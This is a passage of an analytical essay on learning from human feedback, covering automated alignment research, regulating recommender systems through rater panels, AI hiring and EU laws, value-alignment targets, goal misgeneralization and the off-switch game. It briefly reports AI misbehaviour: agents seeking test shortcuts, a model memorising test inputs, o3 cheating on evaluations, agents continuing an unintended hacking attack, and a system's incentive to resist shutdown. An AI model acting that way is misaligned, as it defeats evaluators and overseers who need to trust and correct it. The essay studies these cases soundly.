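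This is partly because benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, as Hong and colleagues point out. Such benchmarks leave out the tasks for which a developer would most need a good judge.

### When there is a number to improve

AI agents do much better at research when they have a score to aim for. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them, and saw how the trained model scored on three to five benchmarks.

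The agents' leading methods also improved the models' scores on a benchmark the agents never saw, for all ten kinds of behaviour. For the seven kinds where human researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

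The experiment had several safeguards to keep the score meaningful. The total was a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one benchmark got zero however well it did on the rest. A second model checked the agents' code for shortcuts, and a separate check rejected methods that damaged a model's other abilities. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Their agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so it makes sense to save people for the parts that need their judgement.

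### What became of the prediction

If someone trained a model to write good poems without asking anyone to judge them, that would be evidence against the prediction in step 5. Li and colleagues came fairly close. Language models wrote their rubrics and marked the answers, so nobody had to rate the model's stories during training. The trained model scored 70.4 on a test of creative writing, compared with 64.6 for the version from Qwen's developers.

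The models that wrote and applied the rubrics had learned from human writing and human ratings, which is probably why the method works. But if everything a model has learned from people counts as feedback, no result could contradict the prediction. Counting Minecraft scripts as feedback had the same problem.

The expectation that developers would need ever more people to compare outputs was wrong, but a narrower version of the prediction has held up better. Developers use automatic checks where tasks allow them, which the prediction always permitted. For other tasks, most of the methods here still rely on people to say what is good. People write principles, explain a hundred grades or label a couple of thousand pairs, and a model applies the result to everything else.

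If step 5 means that people should supply most of the ratings, it now looks like weak advice for routine work such as answering common medical questions. A good rubric and a modest number of expert labels may do as well for less money. The advice is stronger for work like choosing safety research, where model judges are still far behind experts, although the experts hardly agreed with each other until they had discussed it.

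## Whether learning from feedback makes AI easier to regulate

A developer can choose between raters, rubrics and automatic checks by comparing costs. A legislature has a different problem, because some of the properties it wants AI systems to have, such as fairness, are as hard to specify as a scenic view. Step 6 of the argument is that learning from human feedback would help. Shah and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

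1. Legislators can't simply require AI to be "fair", "safe" or "beneficial", because nobody knows how to define these words or how to build systems that live up to them.
2. Legislators can instead require developers to train a system to match what a "reasonable person" would understand by the word.
3. Methods for learning from feedback can carry that understanding into the system.
4. Better methods would therefore let governments regulate properties that they can't define.

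Legislators don't always need a precise definition to write a law. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to keep their staff safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", and inspectors and courts work out what that means for a particular factory. A factory engineer who reads the Act knows roughly what to do, such as putting a guard on the saw, but an engineer who reads that a recommender system must be "beneficial" doesn't know which line of code to change. Feedback methods would give that engineer something to do, so their main contribution would be to make vague laws possible to obey.

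### A recommender system that is good for its users

Shah and colleagues give the example of a recommender system, such as the software that picks your next video. Critics blame these systems for political polarisation and the spread of extremist content, though other researchers dispute this. Companies had already tried to optimise for users' sense of well-being, but the complaints continued, which Shah and colleagues take as a sign that nobody knows how to do it. They suggest training the system to promote whatever people would predict to be good for the user's well-being. If companies refused, legislators could require it.

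Such a law could work as follows, though the proposal doesn't give these details. A regulator picks 500 of the service's users at random and pays them to be raters. Each rater reads about a volunteer's week, including what the volunteer watched and when, and then sees two videos that the service could show next. The rater picks the one more likely to leave the volunteer better off. The company fits a reward model to these choices and uses it to train the recommender.

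An inspector then has to find out whether the company has done this properly. Checking the reward model against the raters' choices isn't enough, because the company still wants people to keep watching and will probably combine the two aims:

$$\text{score} = (1 - w)\,E + w\,B$$

Here $E$ is how long the user is likely to watch, $B$ is how good the video is for them according to the reward model, and $w$ is the weight the company gives to $B$. Suppose an angry political rant has an $E$ of 0.9 and a $B$ of 0.2, while a cookery lesson has an $E$ of 0.6 and a $B$ of 0.9. If $w$ is 0.05, the rant scores 0.87 and the lesson 0.62, so the user gets the rant. The lesson scores higher only if $w$ is above 0.3. A company could have a perfect model of what people think is good for its users and still give its predictions little weight.

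The inspector should therefore test the recommendations themselves. A new panel could judge 1,000 new pairs of videos, and the inspector could count how often the service ranks the panel's choice higher. If it does 700 times, the agreement rate is 70%, give or take about three points. Somebody would have to decide what rate counts as a pass. The inspector might also ask users how they feel a month later, since a panel can be confident but wrong that cookery lessons make people happier.

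This test works however the company built its system. Similarly, the organisers of the Minecraft contests allowed any method and had raters judge the videos. If a company passed with a written rubric or a few hand-coded rules, the regulator would have little reason to object. So human judgement is more clearly needed for the inspection than for the training, and a law that required one training method could prevent companies from using a better one.

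### Rules, standards and the reasonable person

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) gives a speed limit of 45 miles per hour as an example of a rule. A grocery shop's duty to clean up a spill is a standard, because the law requires reasonable care in the circumstances rather than setting a time limit such as three minutes.

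*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Settling the details in advance takes a lot of work, so a rule makes most sense when the same situation comes up often, as it does on the roads. People are also more likely to follow a rule, because looking it up is easier than predicting a court's decision.

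A recommender trained on feedback would be an odd mixture of a rule and a standard. The legislature writes a standard, "good for the user". Training then settles what this means for billions of recommendations before the system makes any of them, as a rule would. Recommending videos is very repetitive, so on Kaplow's account it is worth settling the meaning early. But the company would pay for a rule without getting all of its certainty, because nobody can look up the meaning in the neural network and a court could still decide later that the raters had got it wrong.

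The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why even rules leave questions open. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges "open texture". The people who wrote the rule hadn't thought of toy cars, so they had never decided how much peace and quiet to give up for children's fun, and somebody has to decide that when a toy car turns up.

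A reward model will score the toy car even if no rater has ever considered one, whereas a court knows when a case is of a new kind. The closest equivalent for a trained system would be to detect unfamiliar cases and send them to a new panel, which is another reason for developers to keep collecting feedback.

Courts also apply the reasonable-person test to a particular event after hearing evidence about it. For the spill in the grocery shop, a court might ask how busy the shop was and whether anyone had reported the spill. A rater who compares two videos has a few minutes at most and hears no arguments.

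The reasonable person also differs from the average person. Patel and colleagues distinguish between asking how long shops usually take to clean up a spill and asking how long they should take. They cite a survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, in which people's idea of a reasonable amount tended to fall between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Radios weren't yet standard equipment on tugs, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind what is prudent. A regulator who wants the reasonable person's view should therefore ask raters what a system *ought* to do, and allow courts to overrule their answers.

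### Letting a chatbot play the reasonable person

A company might prefer to use a language model instead of the panel. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) includes a prompt that describes the common-law standard and tells a model to label an answer "reasonable", "neutral" or "unreasonable". A company could label a million recommendations this way at very little cost.

Patel and colleagues tested how well such judgements match people's. They put 25 questions to 500 people and 26 models, asking for the reasonable amount of something, such as the notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. (About half of the people gave the ideal amount instead.) The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers, but some of the medians were far apart:

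| Reasonable amount of | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| A carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Time an employer can stop a former employee from joining a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

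On these questions, the models' answers were more favorable to governments and companies than people's answers were. They also differed from one another much less than people's did, and most models gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice. Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older or more educated.

The models may sometimes have been recalling the law instead of judging what is reasonable. For example, American immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a removal order, and some states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. The researchers also told the models to answer with a number and no reasoning, and gave them none of the facts a court would hear. None of the models had been trained to match a panel, so the study doesn't show that such training would fail. But the study is a good reason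 not to replace the panel with an off-the-shelf model, especially in a dispute between a company and the public.

*Acting with AI* (2026) would avoid judging outputs, because most judges and juries lack the expertise. Its "Reasonable Agent Standard" depends on whether the developer of an AI agent built in particular features, such as a requirement to stop for approval before the agent commits a lot of money or does something irreversible. An inspector can check for such features fairly easily. They would help with Alice's diamond necklace, but a recommender could have all of them and still show someone rants all evening.

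*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes a wider field of research that uses legal rules, principles and methods to specify how AI should behave and to steer it. The paper presents this as a complement to other approaches. It could fit well with learning from feedback, since law would supply the standard and feedback would help a system learn to apply it.

### Choosing the raters and checking the company

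Raters will disagree about what is good for a user, as Shah and colleagues admit. Courts partly address the same problem among jurors by fixing in advance how to choose them and how many must agree. A law could likewise require a random panel of raters and count only the pairs on which two-thirds of them agree. This would settle who decides, but the panel could still be wrong about what matters in life. The rule would also exempt the most divisive videos from the test, and those may be the ones that worried the legislature.

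If the company runs the panel, it can get the answers it wants through its choice of questions and raters. For example, "Which video would this user enjoy more?" and "Which video would this user be glad to have watched?" would produce different recommenders from the same raters. The company could also recruit only its most devoted users. The obvious remedy is for the regulator to publish the instructions, so that outsiders can object to loaded questions, and for an independent body to choose and pay the raters. An independent panel could still be misled by what it sees, but the company would not have chosen raters who are easy to mislead.

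Even with an honest panel, a company can cheat on the inspection. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A video service could similarly change its recommendations when it recognised an inspector's account, so inspectors would need records of what real users saw, with some protection for those users' privacy. Random samples can also miss rare harms. If one recommendation in 1,000 pushes a teenager towards dangerous dieting, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such recommendation. Inspectors would have to look specifically at the people most at risk.

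Companies can fairly complain that they won't know whether they comply until the panel votes. The regulator could publish thousands of past judgements as precedents and promise not to fine a company whose system agrees with them. But companies would then train on the published cases, and their systems might learn those and little else, like the coding agent that memorised its test inputs. To catch this, the regulator would have to keep some cases secret, so companies could never be completely certain that they comply.

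Prejudice is harder to deal with. Suppose most raters feel that a candidate with a foreign accent sounds less professional. A hiring tool trained to match their judgments would mark down such candidates, and it would pass the inspection because the inspector's panel has the same prejudice. Recruiting more raters from the same population wouldn't help. A more varied panel might, and so might asking raters to explain their choices, but the most reliable protection is a law against discrimination that no panel can override. The panel would then decide only what such laws leave open, and legislators would still have to write down part of what they mean by "fair".

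### What existing laws require

New York City has tried to measure fairness with a number. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers employers who use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Once a year, an independent auditor must calculate an *impact ratio* for each sex and ethnic group, and for combinations of them. JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date* gives the formula for tools that select candidates:

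$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate for the group}}{\text{selection rate for the most selected group}}$$

If a tool passes 60 of 200 women and 120 of 300 men, the selection rates are 30% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Any auditor with the same data would get the same answer.

The ratio measures only one part of fairness. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would score close to 1 for every large group, but hardly anyone would call that a fair way to hire. The law also doesn't set an acceptable ratio. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law doesn't require any specific action whatever the result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The department doesn't approve auditors, and it lets employers limit the data used in an audit if the audit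 explains why.

A precise formula hasn't made the law easy to enforce. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. Employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers their software, so nobody can tell how many of the others were breaking it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 116 public audits, which were hard to locate and analyse.

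The state's Comptroller then examined the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the published audits of 32 companies, where the department had found only one. When they phoned the city's hotline to ask about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

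A law based on simple division has done badly, so sceptics who think a reasonable-person law would be impossible to audit cannot assume that a simpler rule would work well. But the existing law's failures also count against the proposal, because a department that struggles to check a ratio would struggle more to recruit panels and test recommendations.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, to have qualities such as "an appropriate level of accuracy". The EU relies on technical standards to supply the details. Committees of experts write these standards, which are detailed and so closer to what Kaplow calls rules. A company that follows a *harmonised standard* gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement. The European Commission first checks each standard against the Act, according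 to its *General FAQ*. Hart described a similar division of labour, in which a legislature sets a general requirement, such as a safe system of work, and leaves the details to a body that knows the industry.

In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for the detailed standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard, on quality management, which covers how a company organises its work, and the rest were still in preparation. Partly because of this delay, the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

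Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that the postponement only bought time. Others are more concerned about who writes the standards that fill in the Act's details. A complainant asked the Commission about the range of experts on the committee that drafts them, according to a document from the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions. In November 2026 the Ombudsman called for more openness in a notice titled *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The worry is much like the one about companies choosing their own raters, because experts on a committee can shape what "appropriate" means, just as raters can shape what "good for the user" means.

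China has come closest to regulating human feedback itself. Article 8 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI covers data labelling, which would naturally include people's ratings of a model's replies. Developers must write clear, specific and workable rules for labellers, train the labellers, and check samples of their work for accuracy. A reasonable-person law would need these safeguards, among others, and they can evidently be written into a statute.

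None of these laws requires a developer to train a system to match a reasonable person's understanding of fairness, safety or anything else, and no law elsewhere seems to. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes American AI laws as limited in number and reach, and says proposed ones are mostly tailored to particular uses and industries. In China, the labelling rules must comply with the rest of the measures, which require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". The state therefore influences what the labellers reward. Training methods that could teach a system what ordinary people mean by "fair" could also teach it what a government wants people to think.

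## Whether learning a designer's intent is progress on value alignment

A government that trains a chatbot to repeat its propaganda may get exactly the behaviour it intended, but few people would call that chatbot aligned with human values. Cases like this are a problem for step 7 of the argument, the claim that learning from human feedback is progress on value alignment.

Shah and colleagues make their case for step 7 in one short paragraph. They start from the argument in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) that a powerful enough AI system with the wrong objective could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. For example, even a system that didn't hate anybody would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because in Russell's words "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". It would be safer to build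 systems that learn people's objectives and pursue those, and human feedback is a natural way for them to learn.

The word "people" is ambiguous here. The proposal's abstract expresses hope for systems that do what their *designers* intend, but the paragraph on value alignment is about *our* objectives. A system has intent alignment if it tries to do what its designer or user wants, and value alignment if its objectives agree with human values. The two are the same only if the designer wants what is good by everyone's standards.

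### Six things a system could align with

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets. They give different answers when Alice, forgetting her rent, asks her assistant for the diamond necklace:

| Target | The assistant does what... | With the necklace, it... |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Alice tells it to do | Buys it |
| Expressed intentions | Alice means | Buys one she would like at a sensible price, and mentions the rent only if "what she means" includes keeping her home |
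| Revealed preferences | Alice's behaviour suggests she prefers | Holds off if she has always put rent before luxuries, but buys it if she has often done the reverse |
| Informed preferences | Alice would want if she were rational and knew the facts | Doesn't buy it, unless she would choose it even knowing about the rent |
| Interests | is objectively best for Alice | Refuses, even if she knows about the rent and insists |
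| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Weighs her right to spend her own money against, say, her landlord's claim to the rent |

Gabriel sees problems with most of these. Following instructions literally can produce results the person didn't want, as when King Midas was granted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Intentions can rest on a mistake, as Alice's does. Behaviour is a poor guide to what is good for people, partly because they adapt to hardship and stop hoping for things they deserve. Even someone's real interests don't settle what an assistant should do for them, since stealing may be in their interest.

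The proposal's answer, that the assistant should check with Alice first, doesn't fit any single row. It is closer to the suggestion in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. A good assistant knows that it may have misunderstood what somebody wants, leaves hard choices to them, and may refuse to help them hurt other people.

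Choosing a training method can also mean choosing which preferences to target. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a 2024 paper on preferences that shift over time, notes that inferring a reward from behaviour targets revealed preferences, while methods that correct for people's biases could be seen as targeting informed preferences.

A designer with harmful aims is a harder case than a forgetful shopper. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could use human feedback to train a model to write hate speech against a particular group. The designer would compare pairs of messages and pick the more hurtful one, and the system might learn to do this well. It would then follow the designer's instructions, intentions and revealed preferences. More information and better reasoning might not change what the designer wants, since Gabriel notes that the philosopher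 David Hume thought both were compatible with any goal. If the hate speech makes money, it may also serve the designer's interests. Aligning the system with values, as in the last row, rules out the hate speech only if somebody other than the designer defines those values.

### Combining people's judgements

One obvious fix is to learn from many people instead of one designer, as developers already do when they train a single reward model on many raters' choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that training this way is equivalent to using a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

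Suppose five raters judge three ways the assistant could respond to Alice:

| | Three raters | Two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Buy at once | Ask first |
| Second | Ask first | Refuse |
| Worst | Refuse | Buy at once |

Buying the necklace at once gets 6 points, 2 from each of the three raters who prefer it. Asking first gets 3 points from those raters and 4 from the other two, for a total of 7. Refusing gets 2. If raters compare every pair equally often, asking first will get the highest score from the reward model, although three of the five raters prefer buying at once. If the developer had left refusals out of the responses, buying would have won by three votes to two.

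Asking first may well be the best response. But the raters didn't choose the voting rule, and the developer may not have realised there was one.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up preferences. Suppose each person's preferences are consistent enough for a *utility function* to represent them, meaning a number for how good each outcome is, and the same is true of the AI system. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved that the system's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

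$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, U_i(x)$$

Here $U_i(x)$ represents how good person $i$ finds outcome $x$, and $w_i$ is that person's weight. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal because people would choose equal weights if they were equally likely to become anyone. The theorem also requires everyone to have the same beliefs about the facts, which is rare.

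Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think other rules are sometimes fairer. For example, when most people would enjoy stories that a chatbot copies from living authors, those authors could have a veto. Gabriel likewise thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles, since people will go on disagreeing about morality. One option is to start from human rights, which have support in many cultures. Another is to ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their place in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel expects they would want AI to be safe, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off.

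People have to argue for these rules and agree on them, because the feedback doesn't supply them. Better methods of learning from feedback would mainly help put the agreed rules into practice. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can only match some particular person's predictions.

### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Even one person's preferences may be a poor substitute for their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it only ranks one thing above another. Values such as honesty, health and beauty are "thick" because they describe something as well as praising it, and they help explain why a person prefers one option to another.

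This matters when a system is used in a new situation. Suppose two raters both prefer the assistant that warns Alice about her rent, one because they value honesty and the other because they disapprove of debt. Alice then asks the assistant to tell her landlord that she has already sent the money, when she hasn't. The first rater would object, but the second might not mind, and their earlier choices don't show this difference.

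Using a single score also assumes that people can always trade one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. This person may have no preference between the two options without considering them equally good. An assistant that scores both will still recommend one unless the scores tie.

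The criticism applies less to narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people can usually trade price against quality when they buy groceries, so a learned reward can work well there. They also point out that raters in RLHF usually judge whether a reply is good *of its kind*, for example helpful or truthful, and seldom report their own desires. Their choices are therefore evidence about a standard, which is close to how Shah and colleagues define feedback. So the criticism is a good one against systems that treat people's preferences as the final goal, but it still allows for systems that use preferences as evidence.

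It is less clear how many researchers make that mistake. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. But they built their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, including the 2017 backflip paper and the InstructGPT paper, so the heavy reliance on preferences is unsurprising.

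### The wrong lesson from correct feedback

A well-meaning designer can give accurate feedback and still get a system with a different goal. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it with the coin elsewhere. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

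The reward was correct, because the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go to the far right" had produced the same behaviour in every training level, so the feedback couldn't favour one over the other. A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), found that an agent trained this way got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline. According to the paper, this small difference may only mean that the agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

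*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as a system keeping its abilities in a new situation but using them for the wrong goal. The researchers showed a language model ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknown values, in which the model asked for each value and then gave the answer. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" Another agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent followed the partner. It did much worse than an agent that moved at random, even though it could see its growing penalties.

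Alice's assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the purchase cost more than $1,000 in every training example where the assistant should have mentioned money. It might learn to question expensive purchases instead of harmful ones, and say nothing when a $200 coat would leave someone short on rent.

Shah, Varma and colleagues confirmed that more varied training prevents the failure in CoinRun, but it is hard to anticipate every kind of variety needed for a system used by millions of people. They imagine an assistant that learned before the Covid pandemic to book restaurants for its user's social life, and keeps recommending them during it, when the user would rather make a video call. Another remedy is for the system to keep every goal that fits the training data and ask a person whenever those goals call for different actions. That could make the system too cautious to be useful,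 because some far-fetched goal will nearly always call for a different action.

It is hard to say how often this happens outside experiments. Shah, Varma and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to go wrong. Their most realistic case is InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop although its developers had trained it to be harmless. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like that.

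A system can also know what its designer intends and do something else, as OpenAI's o3 did when it cheated on METR's tests. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI agents recognised that people had not intended the attack, but continued it. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". In this case, learning the designer's intent was not enough for intent alignment, let alone value alignment.

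### The Specification Trap

Some critics think the trouble starts with the attempt to write down or learn human values at all. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, argues from three premises:

1. Facts about what people choose can't settle what they ought to choose. This is the *is–ought gap*, which goes back to Hume.
2. Some human values have no common measure, so no single score can represent them all. This is the *value pluralism* of the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.
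3. Any fixed statement of values will stop fitting the world, because a capable AI system changes the world and, with it, what the values mean. Spizzirri calls this the *extended frame problem*.

The third premise is the least familiar. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later the system becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that have little to do with how it reached its answer. The training doesn't determine whether "transparent" now means that an explanation is clear or that it is true.

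The problem in each premise has a standard remedy, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine each other. Richer data about people's choices would help with the first problem only if those choices reflected consistent values, and according to the second premise they don't. A developer can address the second problem by keeping a separate score for each value, but the scores must be weighted when the system has to act, and according to the first premise the data can't determine the weights. The third premise implies that any weights the developer chooses will go out of date.

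Spizzirri concludes that a specification isn't enough once it is *closed*, meaning it no longer changes in response to what the system does. This would apply to a reward model, a written constitution or a learned utility function. Regular retraining only replaces one "dead snapshot" with a newer one. Spizzirri would prefer systems that keep forming and revising their values through contact with people, but admits that nobody knows whether this can work, and that such values might drift away from human ones.

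The first two premises are plausible, but they apply to people as well as machines. Parents teach children right and wrong through examples and corrections, and a judge has to weigh freedom against safety with no common measure for the two. Since people manage to act decently anyway, the premises don't show that a machine can't. At most they show that people will still have to make moral choices no matter how much data they have, which Gabriel also argues.

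The third premise is a much stronger objection to a developer who collects feedback once than to one who keeps collecting it. Raters can learn new concepts, although Spizzirri says that new feedback would still use the old ones. For example, once somebody has noticed that a clear explanation may be false, a developer can add this to the raters' instructions and retrain the system. People revise their concepts first, and retraining changes the system later. Spizzirri insists that even hourly retraining would be different in kind from a truly open system, but gives no case in which the difference would matter.

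Spizzirri's conclusion is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Spizzirri accepts that closed specifications are often adequate for limited, supervised tools, and doesn't claim to have ruled out every closed method for more autonomous systems.

### Neither solvable nor sufficient

Großmann's November 2026 paper makes three claims. The first is that alignment isn't well defined. If harmful results count as proof of misalignment, people can explain any failure after the fact by calling it misalignment. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in the year 2000. Its makers might have been delighted, but if Transformers later did great harm, people could decide that the system had been misaligned all along. Judging a system against a target fixed in advance avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose the target. People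 disagree about it and change their minds, and using AI may itself change what they want.

The second claim is that alignment can't be solved even with a definite target. Checking that a neural network always meets a requirement can take impractically long, and for sufficiently general programs no method can do it in every case. Training relies on proxies for the target, and monitors miss some failures. Even rare failures add up, so a chatbot that goes wrong once in a million replies will do so a thousand times a day if it gives a billion replies daily.

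The third claim is that alignment isn't sufficient, because well-behaved systems can cause harm together. In one study that Großmann cites, agents built from models that had learned to follow Anthropic's constitution worked in teams. The teams met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. AI can also cause damage by making harmless things easy to do in large numbers, for example when thousands of people use it to send comments to a public body that can only read a few hundred.

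"Not solvable" here means that nobody can guarantee alignment in every situation. The same is true of ordinary software, yet engineers still write programs they can trust with a particular job. Großmann grants that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, and that alignment is an important form of risk control. The evidence doesn't fully support the third claim because, as the paper acknowledges, none of the studies established that the individual agents were aligned to begin with. But the general point seems right, since a team of honest salespeople can still sell too many people loans they can't afford.

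Step 7 says only that learning from feedback is *progress*. A method can be progress on a problem without solving it, so the second and third claims don't refute step 7. The first claim is a stronger objection, because it is hard to measure progress towards a target that nobody has agreed on. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and defined value alignment as an ongoing process between people and AI systems. Under that definition alignment is never finished, though a system that learns from people continually would presumably be better at taking part in the process than one that can't.

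### Intent alignment as one part of the problem

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the backflip paper, has long used "alignment" in the narrower sense. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, a 2018 blog post, he calls a system aligned with a person if it is *trying* to do what that person wants. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks you like them is aligned in this sense, even if you prefer oranges, and more information would fix its mistake. He regards alignment as only one part of making advanced AI turn out well.

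Learning a designer's intent does look like an important part of value alignment. Suppose an assembly of citizens agreed on a fair set of principles for AI. Their work would be wasted if developers couldn't get a system to do what they intended, which in this case would be to follow those principles. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), which Gabriel co-wrote, similarly says that alignment with instructions and intentions may be a stepping stone to alignment with the values of a society.

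The first difficulty with this reply is that it assumes developers can perfect the method before deciding on the values. Gabriel calls this the "simple thesis" and doubts it, because the method may favour some values over others. Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the actions that produce the largest total reward. That suits a moral theory such as utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise happiness, better than a theory on which people have rights that no amount of benefit to others can override.

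The other difficulty is that better intent alignment also helps designers with bad intentions. A government that wants propaganda benefits from a chatbot that does what its designers intend. Whether the research makes the world safer therefore depends on who uses it and what laws they must obey. Shah and colleagues expect the benefits to be much larger than the harms, but do not estimate either. Giving up the research would not clearly be an improvement, because a developer who wants a model to refuse to write propaganda also needs a way to make it behave as intended.

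### Systems that accept correction

Russell responds to the fear of catastrophe by proposing building systems that are unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, shows why such a system might let people switch it off. In the game, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know whether the action would achieve that.

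Suppose Alice's assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the necklace would be good for her, worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that it would be bad, worth −10:

| The assistant... | If the necklace is good for her | If it is bad for her | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Waits for Alice to decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best, because Alice will stop the purchase when it would be bad for her. The paper writes the advantage of waiting as

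$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(U)\,U\big] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\big)$$

where $U$ is how good the action is for the person and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that they allow it. Here $\Delta$ is 6 − 2 = 4. If the person always decides correctly, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting.

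The result depends heavily on the person's judgement. Suppose Alice makes the right decision only 70% of the time, whether the necklace is good or bad for her. Waiting is then worth 4.2 − 1.2 = 3 points, which is still better than buying at once. At 60%, waiting and buying are worth the same, and below that the assistant does better to ignore her. With these payoffs, the assistant defers to Alice only if she is more likely to be right than it is, so an assistant that is 99% sure would overrule almost anyone. Overruling someone is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't give the child an off switch.

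The game also assumes that the person knows whether the action is good for them. In the proposal's example, Alice has forgotten about her rent, so she would approve the purchase whether or not it was good for her. Waiting would then be worth only 2 points, the same as buying at once, so the assistant has to tell her about the rent before it asks.

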